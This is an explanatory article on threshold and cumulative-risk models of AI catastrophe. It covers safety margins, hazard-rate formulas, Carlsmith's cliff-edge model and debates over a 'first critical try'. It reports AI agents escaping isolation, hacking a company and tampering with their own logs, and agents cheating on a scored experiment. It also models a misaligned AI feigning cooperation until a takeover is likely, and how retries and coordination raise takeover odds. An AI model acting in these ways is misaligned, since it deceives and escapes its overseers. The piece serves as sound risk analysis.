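# Threshold and cumulative-risk models of catastrophe when AI capability outpaces safety

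## Capability, safety and the chance of catastrophe over time

Threshold and cumulative-risk models are simplified mathematical descriptions of how an AI disaster could happen if developers make AI systems more capable faster than they learn to make them safe. In a threshold model, disaster happens when, and only when, the most capable system passes the level its developer can handle safely. In a cumulative-risk model, each month of running a dangerous system, or each advance to a stronger one, adds to the chance of disaster, but no single level of capability triggers it. The choice of model affects how many months safety research can safely lag behind capability research, and so whether slowing AI development would help.

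### What counts as catastrophe

Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses this definition in a model of how regulators might pace AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, defines loss of control slightly more loosely, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible.

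Authors disagree about whether loss of control must be irreversible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that some, including the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, leave room for people to regain control. They propose three grades. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as human extinction would be. The models require a permanent loss of control, but not extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes such an outcome, permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive and even prosper but humanity loses any meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining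 it.

An irreversible event happens at most once, so the probability that it has happened by a given date never decreases as the date moves later. Recoverable accidents can recur, and people can learn from them.

Experts differ widely on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list three conditions that would have to be present: AI systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) rates current capabilities as insufficient for loss of control but describes growing evidence of the component abilities. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 illustrates some of these abilities, though it caused no permanent loss of control. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests in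 isolation from one another. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

### Why safety could fall behind

AI developers now use AI to build new AI systems. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026, according to figures cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Better systems can do more of this work and do it faster, which leads to still better systems.

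The loop speeds up if research effort grows faster than improvements become harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues express this balance as r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Estimates from historical data put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. At those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if there were no other bottlenecks. Possible bottlenecks include computing power for experiments, training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more.

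Faster research makes capability outpace safety only if safety research speeds up less. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this, which is that safety is harder to measure than capability. A developer can time a program to see whether a new model writes faster code. It is much harder to tell whether the model is safer, because a model that hides its misbehaviour may score as well as one that behaves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also worry about an "oversight gap" between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight people achieve. The gap grows if AI produces code and experiments faster than people can review them, or if researchers lose their hands-on knowledge of the systems. It could also shrink if AI takes over routine work, leaving people more time for review, or supplies better monitoring tools.

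There is some evidence that AI can also speed up safety research. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weaker model's own performance and the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. This is a large speed-up, but people had already chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment is weak evidence about the parts of safety research that have no good measure of success.

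### Capability and safety on one scale

The models put capability and safety on a single scale so that the two can be compared. Gan uses an index from 0 to 1, with milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A value of 0 corresponds to AI that fully automates coding, and 1 to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between these two milestones is the takeoff period.

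The capability frontier is the most capable AI system a developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range is the set of capability levels the developer can build and deploy safely. Both terms come from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. The safety margin is how far the top of the safety range is above the capability frontier, and it is negative when the frontier is past the top of the range.

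"Safely" has to mean within a stated level of risk, since zero risk is not achievable. A developer who accepts a 1 in 100 chance of losing control in a year has a safety range that includes more capable systems than the range of a developer who insists on 1 in 10,000, so a system can be safe by the first developer's standard but not by the second's.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer's frontier starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.04 a month, while the top of the safety range starts at 0.32 and rises by 0.02 a month.

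| Month | Capability frontier | Top of safety range | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.56 | −0.12 |

For six months safety advances at half the speed of capability and is still sufficient. After that it is insufficient.

The lag expresses the shortfall in months, as the time between the date a capability level is reached and the later date at which it could have been reached safely. This developer's frontier reaches 0.68 in month 12 and the safety range reaches it in month 18, so the lag is six months. Until safety catches up, any figure for the current lag is a forecast, because it depends on safety work that has not happened yet. If safety research sped up after month 12 and raised the top of the range by 0.06 a month, the lag at 0.68 would be two months; at 0.01 a month, it would be a year.

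A second developer might have a frontier at 0.50 and a safety range that stops at 0.40, with both rising by 0.02 a month. Safety keeps pace with capability, but every new system is unsafe by the developer's own standard. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the level of risk from its growth using a gap G, defined as AI capability minus the capacity to control it. G widens whenever capability grows faster than control, though the margin may remain adequate for some time. Even a constant gap may already be unsafe. Important changes to deployed systems may also come faster than people can assess them and respond. This mismatch isn't necessarily unsafe, because existing restrictions may cover the change, or the developer can hold the system back until the response is ready.

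Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that one overall score could hide a serious weakness in a single safeguard behind improvements elsewhere. The numbers in the table are aids to reasoning, and nobody can currently measure such values for a real developer.

How fast the margin shrinks also depends on the kind of safety problem. *Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) presents an earlier version of this picture, a curve showing the level of safety needed at each level of capability. The curve flattens once a "once-and-done" problem is solved, and further gains in capability need no further safety work. If the problem is "ongoing", the curve keeps rising, so safety research has to keep advancing as capability grows.

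### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

The cumulative models also use a hazard rate to add up risk over time, as actuaries do for deaths and engineers do for machine failures. The hazard rate, written h(t), is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at time t, given that it has not happened yet.

Let Q(t) be the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t, with Q(0) = 1. During a short interval Δt the chance of catastrophe, given none so far, is about h(t)Δt. To be free of catastrophe at the end of the interval, the world has to reach its beginning and then get through it, which means multiplying two probabilities:

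Q(t + Δt) ≈ Q(t) × (1 − h(t)Δt)

Subtracting Q(t) from both sides, dividing by Δt and letting the interval shrink towards zero gives

dQ/dt = −h(t) Q(t)

Dividing both sides by Q(t) turns the left side into the rate of change of ln Q, the natural logarithm of Q. So ln Q starts at 0 and falls at the rate h(t). By the end of the period it has fallen by the sum of all the hazard along the way. That sum is the cumulative hazard H:

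H = ∫ h(t) dt

It follows that ln Q = −H and Q = e^(−H). The probability P that catastrophe has happened by the end of the period is the remainder:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. Since e^(−0.12) is about 0.887, the probability P of catastrophe within the year is about 0.113, or 11 percent. Adding the monthly figures would give 12 percent, which is too high because it counts the later months in full even for cases where catastrophe has already happened. The error is small over one year, but over ten years the same hazard rate gives H = 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, while P is about 70 percent.

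The probability of catastrophe, P, depends only on the cumulative hazard, H. A hazard rate of 0.02 a month for six months, then zero for six months, also gives H = 0.12 and the same 11 percent. Halving H nearly halves P when H is small, but has a smaller proportional effect when H is large. Cutting H from 0.12 to 0.06 lowers P from 11.3 to 5.8 percent, while cutting it from 1.2 to 0.6 lowers P only from 70 to 45 percent.

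Hazard can also build up with capability as well as time. If training a stronger model is dangerous in itself, each advance adds to H whether it takes a week or a year. A model can add this hazard to the hazard that builds up over time, because hazard per unit of capability multiplied by units gained and hazard per month multiplied by months are both plain numbers without units. The cliff-edge model, the threshold model described at the start, also fits the formula. Its hazard rate is zero while the frontier is inside the safety range and so high outside it that catastrophe follows almost at once.

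The formula works for any hazard rate but does not determine which rate to use. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan's numerical scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements.

### What raises the danger in each model

- In the cliff-edge model, disaster becomes more likely when the safety margin turns negative.
- Under state risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for risk that accrues with the time spent in a condition, such as having a model of a given capability in use, it becomes more likely with time under exposure.
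- Under transition risk, which accrues with moving to a new condition, such as building a stronger model, it becomes more likely with the distance advanced.
- In models of lasting harm, it becomes more likely with the damage that earlier failures have done and that nobody has repaired.

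## The cliff-edge model: catastrophe once capability exceeds the safe range

The cliff-edge model starts from the rule that developers must not build AI systems beyond the level they can handle safely. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) draws this rule as two lines on a diagram, one for the capability frontier and one for the top of the safety range. The frontier has to stay below the top of the range all the way up to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The cliff-edge model is the strictest reading of this diagram because it assumes there is no danger inside the range and that catastrophe is certain outside it.

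Capability in this diagram covers both what a system can do and what its developer lets it do, so the same model counts as more capable with internet access than in a sealed test environment. A system also counts towards the frontier before its developer releases it. In August 2026 Anthropic described a stronger model, "Model 2", that it had trained internally and did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 still raised Anthropic's frontier by Carlsmith's definition.

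The top of the safety range depends partly on facts about AI that nobody chooses, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce "scheming", in which an AI deceives its developers to gain power. Carlsmith says someone who thinks the problem is easy might draw the top very high, and someone who thinks AI is safe by default might not draw a limit at all.

### Three ways to stay inside the range

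Carlsmith names three "security factors" that developers and governments can improve.

- **Safety progress** raises the top of the range. Researchers might learn to shape an AI's motivations better, or to limit the harm it could do if it went rogue, for instance by making the world's computer systems harder to hack.
- **Risk evaluation** tracks both lines and forecasts where the next system will put them. Its tools include tests for dangerous abilities and "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to build or use. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported.
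- **Capability restraint** holds the frontier back. A company can do this through its own caution, and governments can do it through law, limits on computing power or agreements with one another.

Carlsmith imagines an expedition in a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. Safety progress is like a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is like a weak flashlight, and capability restraint is like the ability to stand still until the way is clear. The flashlight doesn't remove any slime, but the explorers need it to know when to stop.

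### Two feedback loops

AI can help move each line. In a second essay, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI helps build stronger AI. In the safety loop, developers use AI they can already handle safely to improve the three security factors. That gives them safe access to stronger AI, which can improve the factors further. This safety work could include studying AI's motivations, fixing software flaws, watching for rogue systems, forecasting risks, or helping rival governments verify that each is keeping an agreement.

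The safety loop can keep the frontier inside the safe range by outpacing the capability loop or by restraining it. Carlsmith said in a 2025 talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, that one or the other has to happen at every stage. However, a developer who stops building stronger AI has to do safety work with the systems it already has.

The danger is greatest if AI takes over capability research while people still do most of the safety research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that human safety researchers would then probably run out of time, unless little safety work remained or developers greatly restrained capability development. Carlsmith proposes an intermediate goal, which is to build AI that can safely do alignment research (research on making AI behave as intended) at the level of top human experts. Building such a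 system should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build a safe superintelligence on their own, they could also build this system first and then have many more researchers for the remaining work.

### Where AI helps most before it can take over

The safety loop is most useful at capability levels where AI can greatly improve the security factors but cannot yet disempower humanity. Carlsmith calls this range the "sweet spot". Whether an AI can disempower humanity depends on human defenses as well as on the AI itself. Better cybersecurity, for example, could extend the sweet spot to higher capability levels by closing off routes to a takeover.

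If developers can manage only a limited slowdown, this zone is an attractive place for it. A pause before the zone mostly gives human researchers more time, while a pause inside it also allows more research by AIs. A pause after it means working with systems that could already take over. But Carlsmith doubts that the amount of slowdown available is fixed. An early slowdown could give governments practice and make a later one easier, and people have good reason to distrust a developer who races toward dangerous capabilities and promises to slow down at the last moment.

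The safety range may extend past this zone into what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. A developer could still operate there safely if it had learned enough about controlling AI's motivations. This safety is more fragile because it no longer depends on the AI being unable to disempower humanity.

The helpful zone may also not exist, because AI good enough to transform safety research might already be good enough to take over. Or developers might cross it too quickly. If it spanned six months of progress at today's speed, a developer progressing twice as fast would cross it in three months. Even with plenty of time, developers might fail to get useful safety work out of their systems.

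### The time to the edge

How long safety can go on advancing more slowly than capability depends on the margin and the two speeds. Let M be the safety margin today, c the distance the frontier rises in a month, and s the distance the top of the safety range rises in a month. After t months the frontier has risen by ct and the top of the range by st, so the remaining margin is

M − (c − s)t

Setting this to zero gives the time to the edge, T:

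T = M / (c − s)

The developer in the earlier table had a margin of 0.12, and its frontier rose 0.02 a month faster than its safety range, so T was 0.12 / 0.02, or six months. If s is at least c, the frontier never reaches the edge.

Capability has no natural unit, so we can define one unit as the amount the frontier now advances in a month. Suppose the margin is 12 units and safety advances at three quarters of capability's speed. Then c is 1, s is 0.75, and the margin shrinks by 0.25 units a month, so it lasts 48 months. The table compares this case with two ways AI could speed up research.

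| Case | Capability speed | Safety speed | Months to the edge | Capability gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present speeds | 1 | 0.75 | 48 | 48 |
| Capability alone doubles | 2 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Both double | 2 | 1.5 | 24 | 48 |

Doubling only capability's speed cuts the time by a factor of five, because the margin then shrinks by 1.25 units a month instead of 0.25. To keep the original 48 months, safety would have to speed up to 1.75 units a month, 2.3 times its present speed, while capability only doubled.

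When both speeds double, the developer reaches the edge in half the time but at the same level of capability. That level, cT = M / (1 − s/c), depends on the margin and the ratio of the two speeds. This matters if the developer is aiming for a particular level of capability. If superintelligence were 40 months of present progress away, the developer could reach it safely at present speeds or with both speeds doubled. If only the speed of capability doubled, the developer would go over the edge about halfway there.

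METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete reliably on its own. That length now doubles about every four months, up from every seven months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If each doubling counts as an equal step in capability, progress is 1.75 times as fast as before. In the example, the same speed-up from today's pace, with safety unchanged, would leave 12 months. Anthropic also reported in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Neither figure measures the speed of safety, which is also part of the formula.

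The formula assumes constant speeds, but a feedback loop would make them rise. When speeds change, capability reaches the edge once the difference between c and s, added up over time, equals M. If capability's speed in the example doubled every year and safety's stayed the same, the margin would last between 14 and 15 months. If both doubled every year, it would last about 23 months. A developer who projected today's speeds forward would expect 48 months in either case.

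In the cliff-edge model, safety can therefore advance more slowly than capability while a margin remains, but any lag after that is catastrophic. At present speeds, frontier capability would reach a level in month 49 that the safe range would reach about ten days later. That lag would be as catastrophic as one of ten years, because a safety result that arrives after control is lost cannot restore it.

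### Whether a comparable safety loop exists

The case in which both speeds double assumes that AI can help safety research about as much as capability research. Some critics instead expect safety research to stay at a disadvantage and each gain in capability to widen the gap. In their view, safety could catch up only if capability stopped advancing.

One reason safety could fall behind capability is that safety research may lack feedback that is both direct and safe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher's note to colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the two kinds of research. A developer can try an idea for making AI more capable and lose little but money if it fails. The direct test of an idea for making superintelligence safe is to build a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Researchers have to use indirect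 tests instead, and an AI trained to pass those may learn to produce work that merely looks good to its human judges. According to the note, the two kinds of research also have no common measure of speed. Researchers need to solve the safety problem for a given level of capability before that level arrives, which is the condition for avoiding catastrophe in the cliff-edge model.

Carlsmith accepts part of this objection but thinks it applies unevenly. Much alignment research looks like ordinary science, where researchers run experiments and test predictions, and people have a good record of judging such work. Conceptual research, such as deciding whether an overall argument for safety is sound, is harder to judge because no experiment or proof settles it. Carlsmith hopes AI can first do a great deal of experimental work, including work on how to check AI's conceptual research. Capability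 research also has evaluation problems, which could slow the capability loop, although researchers there can usually try again after a mistake.

The results Anthropic has published so far fit this mixed view. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the methods from the experiment in which AI agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap between two models worked on new tasks. The agents' best method closed 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. The second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers used the best method to train Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, they found no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so this is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale. Some agents also cheated. One was supposed to find better ways for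 a strong model to learn from a weak one, but noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it. The researchers caught the cheating and disqualified the results, but such tricks would be harder to spot in research with no clear measure of success.

Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom Carlsmith quotes, raise a second objection, that people need to solve alignment before they can safely rely on AI to help solve it. A power-seeking AI might do honest work on capability but sabotage work on safety. For related reasons, leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have favored a long pause during which people would enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced humans.

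Defenders of the safety loop reply that the first AI researchers need not be superintelligent, so aligning them may be much easier than the full problem. Even a small share of their labor could then be enough. If AI supplied the equivalent of 3 million years of expert work per year and developers gave a fifth of it to safety, two months would yield 100,000 years of work, as much as 10,000 people could do in a decade. The disagreement is mostly about whether today's methods can produce AI trustworthy enough to do that work, because no amount of labor will help if they can't.

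### Several developers

Each developer has its own capability frontier and its own safety range. In the cliff-edge model, the first developer whose frontier passes the edge of its safety range causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the time until catastrophe is the shortest time any developer takes to reach its edge.

Suppose one developer has 48 months before it reaches its edge, as in the example. A rival's capability advances just as fast, but it has a margin of only 6 and a safety speed of 0.5. The rival reaches its edge in 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12 months, so the world also has only 12 months. Further safety work by the first developer doesn't extend that time if it keeps the results to itself. If it shares its methods and the rival's safety speed rises to 0.75, the rival's time doubles to 24 months.

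A developer in the lead can also slow down on its own for a while. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead". If the first developer stopped advancing for four months and its safety research continued at 0.75 a month, its margin would grow from 12 to 15. That margin would last 60 months at the old speeds, so the developer would reach the edge in month 64 instead of month 48, a delay of 16 months. But a developer that wants to stay ahead can pause only as long as its lead lasts, and the pause doesn't stop a rival that will cross the edge first. A developer that drops out of the race altogether leaves the danger from the remaining developers in place, except where its published safety research helps them.

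Competition may make developers unwilling to stop, but it doesn't have to. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. One believes the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the country has reason to rush too, since building it first lowers the risk and gives the country more influence afterwards. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, which may well outweigh any advantage from winning. It can be stable for both countries to rush or for both to hold back, so the outcome depends largely on what each expects the other to do. A country that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway.

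### Which safety range, and how safe

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth criticized the model in comments on *AI for AI safety*. He asked whose range and whose frontier the diagram shows, given that humanity's survival depends on every developer. The safety range is defined as what a developer can build safely, and he found the word "can" ambiguous. It could mean what a company would manage in practice, with its actual staff and their mistakes, or what it could handle if it did everything right by current knowledge, which in his view no company of more than about ten people has ever done in a new field.

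If the first developer's margin were 12 on paper but 4 in practice, it would have 16 months instead of 48. The cliff-edge model should use the practical range, because catastrophe depends on what developers do.

Wentworth also questioned why the model treats the two lines as separate, since their average and the difference between them would describe the situation equally well. Separate lines would make sense if they were mostly independent or if most actions affected only one of them, but he thought neither was true. Carlsmith replied that the earlier essay had discussed multiple developers and had listed the gap between "can" and "would" among its simplifications. He agreed that the lines are not independent, but he found it natural to think of risk as rising with capability and of safety as having to keep up, and he did not see how the alternatives would be better. He attributed much of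 the disagreement to taste.

The choice of description doesn't affect the time to the edge, because the formula uses only the margin and the difference between the speeds. But the link between the lines matters when judging whether a particular piece of research helps. Suppose a new technique makes AI systems easier to oversee and also easier to train. If it adds 0.1 to safety's speed and 0.2 to capability's, the developer in the example has about 34 months left instead of 48. Someone who counted only the benefits to safety would think the technique helped.

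Carlsmith also concedes, in a footnote to *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, that safe deployment is a matter of degree, and that the model works for any chosen probability of failure. The top of the range then marks where risk equals that probability, with lower risk below it and higher risk above. Another footnote lists differences in the probability and severity of harm among the diagram's omissions.

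A cliff edge therefore requires the lines for low and high risk to be close together. Suppose a developer's margin is 12 to the line where the yearly risk of losing control is 1 percent, and 13 to the line where it is 50 percent. If the frontier rises by 1 a month and both lines rise by 0.75, the frontier passes the 1 percent line in month 48 and the 50 percent line in month 52, so treating them as a single edge loses little accuracy. If the margin to the 50 percent line were 40, the frontier would not pass it until month 160, and the developer would spend more than nine years at a yearly risk between 1 and 50 percent.

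## What would make the edge sharp or gradual

AI skills can improve smoothly while the chance of catastrophe jumps. Whether this happens depends on when AIs become able to take control, when they would choose to try, and how fast developers are advancing at that point.

### How smooth progress could end in a sudden jump

People who expect a sharp edge usually place it where an AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage". Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) defines this roughly as the AI being able to kill or disempower all humans if it tries.

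The ability to take over could arrive quickly even if each of the AI's skills improves slowly, because a takeover would probably need many things to go right. If it takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the AI completes each one independently with probability q, its chance of completing the whole plan is q^10.

| Chance of completing each step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
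| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

Raising q, the AI's chance of success at each step, from 50 to 80 percent adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of a ten-step takeover, while raising it from 80 to 95 percent adds 49. Extra defenses that force the AI through twenty steps delay this rise but make it steeper. The rise comes earlier if the AI can retry failed steps without anyone noticing. With one such retry per step, an AI that succeeds at 80 percent of its attempts would complete all ten steps 66 percent of the time.

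A misaligned AI could sharpen the edge further by waiting. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 (because its developer shuts it down), and continued cooperation at 0.6. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, its expected value is p, so the AI cooperates until p passes 0.6. Even if its chance of success rises smoothly for years, the risk of takeover jumps from zero to 60 percent when p crosses that threshold, and until then people see only good behavior.

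An AI that waits risks being retrained or replaced by its developer. An AI with little to lose might have a 20 percent chance of success now and a 30 percent chance next month. Waiting is better unless the chance of losing its goals or its position within the month is above one third, since two thirds of 30 percent is 20 percent. Developers who frequently replace their models therefore give misaligned AIs a reason to try early, when they will probably fail.

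Fast progress can make a gradual edge act like a sharp one. *The Problem* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Suppose the danger rises from negligible to overwhelming over a range of capability that takes a year to cross at today's pace. At ten times that pace, which the estimates of Chan, Winter and colleagues allow for, developers would cross it in about five weeks, and at thirty times, in 12 days. If people need six months to notice a problem, understand it and fix it, they have time only if progress is no more than twice as fast as today.

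### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the best-known argument that humanity will get only one chance. He set it out in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and defended it at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The argument goes roughly like this:

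1. At some point an AI, or a group of AIs, will be powerful enough to kill everyone if it tries.
2. From then on, survival depends on what the AI chooses to do. If people have got its motivations badly wrong, they don't get to try again.
3. People can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. Those systems differ from the dangerous ones in many ways. In particular, a weak AI that reasons correctly knows it can't win.
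4. In a new and poorly understood field, methods that passed their tests usually fail the first time they face real conditions.
5. Methods for aligning AI will therefore probably fail the first time everyone's survival depends on them.

For the third step, Yudkowsky compares the problem to choosing someone to look after a billion dollars. Lending the person ten dollars first proves little, because a thief can work out that ten dollars isn't worth stealing.

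Yudkowsky illustrates the fourth with space probes. NASA spent $813 million on the Mars Observer and lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked and built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth had reproduced. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had learned from earlier probes. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their systems far less well than those engineers understood theirs.

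A plan for correcting mistakes may also fail. Engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, similarly argues from the history of science that most theories don't work on their first real try. Carlsmith notes that this could apply to theories about what an AI can do as well as what it wants. For example, a developer who relies on a model being too weak to escape is also making a critical try.

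None of this requires a sudden jump in capability. Yudkowsky's example is the German invasion of France in 1940. France could see the army crossing the border one battalion after another, but could not rebuild its defenses between battalions. He also allows, in *AGI Ruin*, that ordinary science could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

The first two steps establish that a mistake could be permanent, but not that one is likely. Carlsmith points out that taking a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because the water could contain a deadly poison, but it isn't worrying because poison is so unlikely. The case for a cliff edge depends on the third and fourth steps, which concern how much people can learn from weaker systems.

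### How much weaker systems can teach

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* in a 2022 essay, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accuses Yudkowsky of treating two claims as the same: that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from failures before it. Christiano thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments and from trial and error, as in ordinary research and development.

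Carlsmith similarly argues that people can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, including takeover attempts they catch. They also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practicing in safer conditions that are similar enough. He thinks the real worry is that no safe conditions will be similar enough, perhaps because AIs will be working against the tests, but that is a separate claim that needs its own defense.

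Yudkowsky replies that he never denied that people can learn from weaker systems. NASA learned from earlier probes and would have failed sooner without them. He doubts that people will learn enough. Several readers of his post concluded that the disagreement is about how much knowledge carries over from weak systems to strong ones, and that the post doesn't settle it. One reader, citing research on forecasting, argued that similar cases can usually teach people something, and that anyone who says one future step will differ crucially from all earlier ones has to explain why.

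Another reader's first reason was that developers tend to change many things at once between generations of AI. The second was that a capable AI may be able to tell a test from the real situation, which a rocket can't do. The third was that a large group of AIs running a research program would meet ideas and arguments that no test had exposed them to, and these might change their goals. This reader expected several critical tries, because each generation of AI would help build the next and any of them could go wrong.

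In a comment on the post, the researcher Sam Marks described something closer to the cumulative models. In his view, each level of capability has its own probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, which people can lower by using weaker AIs to prepare. He expected this to go on for a limited number of rounds, until either catastrophe struck or people handed over to AIs that could manage the rest.

Suppose there are ten such levels and each carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through them all is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. If preparation halves the danger at each new level, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the chance of getting through all ten rises to 81 percent. Every level is a critical try in both cases, but there is no single edge.

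Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers of early human-level AI give top priority to safeguards that let them catch and correct a misaligned model if they build one. The title compares these safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. This could work for models that people can still catch and retrain. Yudkowsky would say that the plan itself has to work on the first try, since nobody can repair it after it fails against an AI that is able to take over.

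### What would blur the edge

Carlsmith doubts that there has to be a single moment when an AI becomes able to take over. Any attempt has some probability of success, so each new system may instead be only a little more likely to succeed than the last. Several AIs might also be able to take over together even if none could do it alone.

| Kind of advantage | What a takeover requires | Carlsmith's view of preventing it |
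|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to try together | Harder, because people may need AIs to restrain other AIs |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short time, without agreeing to | Harder still, because cutting off communication doesn't prevent it |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a longer time, without agreeing to | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case |

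Many AIs of differing strength could make the edge more gradual by keeping one another in check. How much this helps depends on how independent they are. If a takeover needs three AIs and each has a 10 percent chance of joining, the chance that all three join is 0.1 percent when they decide independently, but 10 percent when they are copies of one model that always decide alike.

Events can also push different AIs in the same direction. Christiano, whom Carlsmith quotes, thinks an unrecoverable failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail and make the crisis worse, which would cause more failures. Carlsmith adds that one AI's visible attempt could prompt others to join it. In such cases, catastrophe could come within days, even after years of apparent safety.

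Failed takeover attempts could serve as warnings. Suppose five misaligned AIs differ in their goals or their patience, so that the first attempts a takeover when its chance of success is 10 percent, and the others wait until their chances are 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. The first attempt will probably fail. But if people change nothing, the chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 15 percent. Early failures protect people only if people respond by preventing later attempts. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that an AI's first takeover attempt is also a one-shot problem, and so might be expected to fail. Another reader was very skeptical that a failed attempt would lead to lasting prevention.

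People can also strengthen the world's defenses. Carlsmith suggests better cybersecurity and monitoring, as well as using AI to detect manipulation and to develop faster medical tests and vaccines against engineered diseases. Competition from ordinary AIs would make it harder for a rogue one to gain a large share of money and influence. These defenses lower the chance that any one takeover attempt succeeds and give people more opportunities to notice it. But if the defenses are themselves AI agents, they partly replace the danger of one AI taking over with the danger of several doing so together. Carlsmith's suggestions for limiting this danger include tools that aren't agents, defenses that people can check for themselves, and restrictions on how AIs communicate.

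Carlsmith treats humanity's vulnerability as a matter of degree, even after AIs become able to disempower us. It grows as AIs have more routes to a takeover, as those routes get easier, and as fewer AIs have to take part or coordinate. More routes matter because the AI has to reject every one of them. If training has an independent 90 percent chance of making an AI reject each route, the chance that it is willing to use at least one is 10 percent with one route and about 65 percent with ten. Easier routes matter because a higher chance of success can tempt an AI with only mild ambitions. Carlsmith thinks arguments about AI risk too often assume the extreme case, in which AIs could take over easily in many ways.

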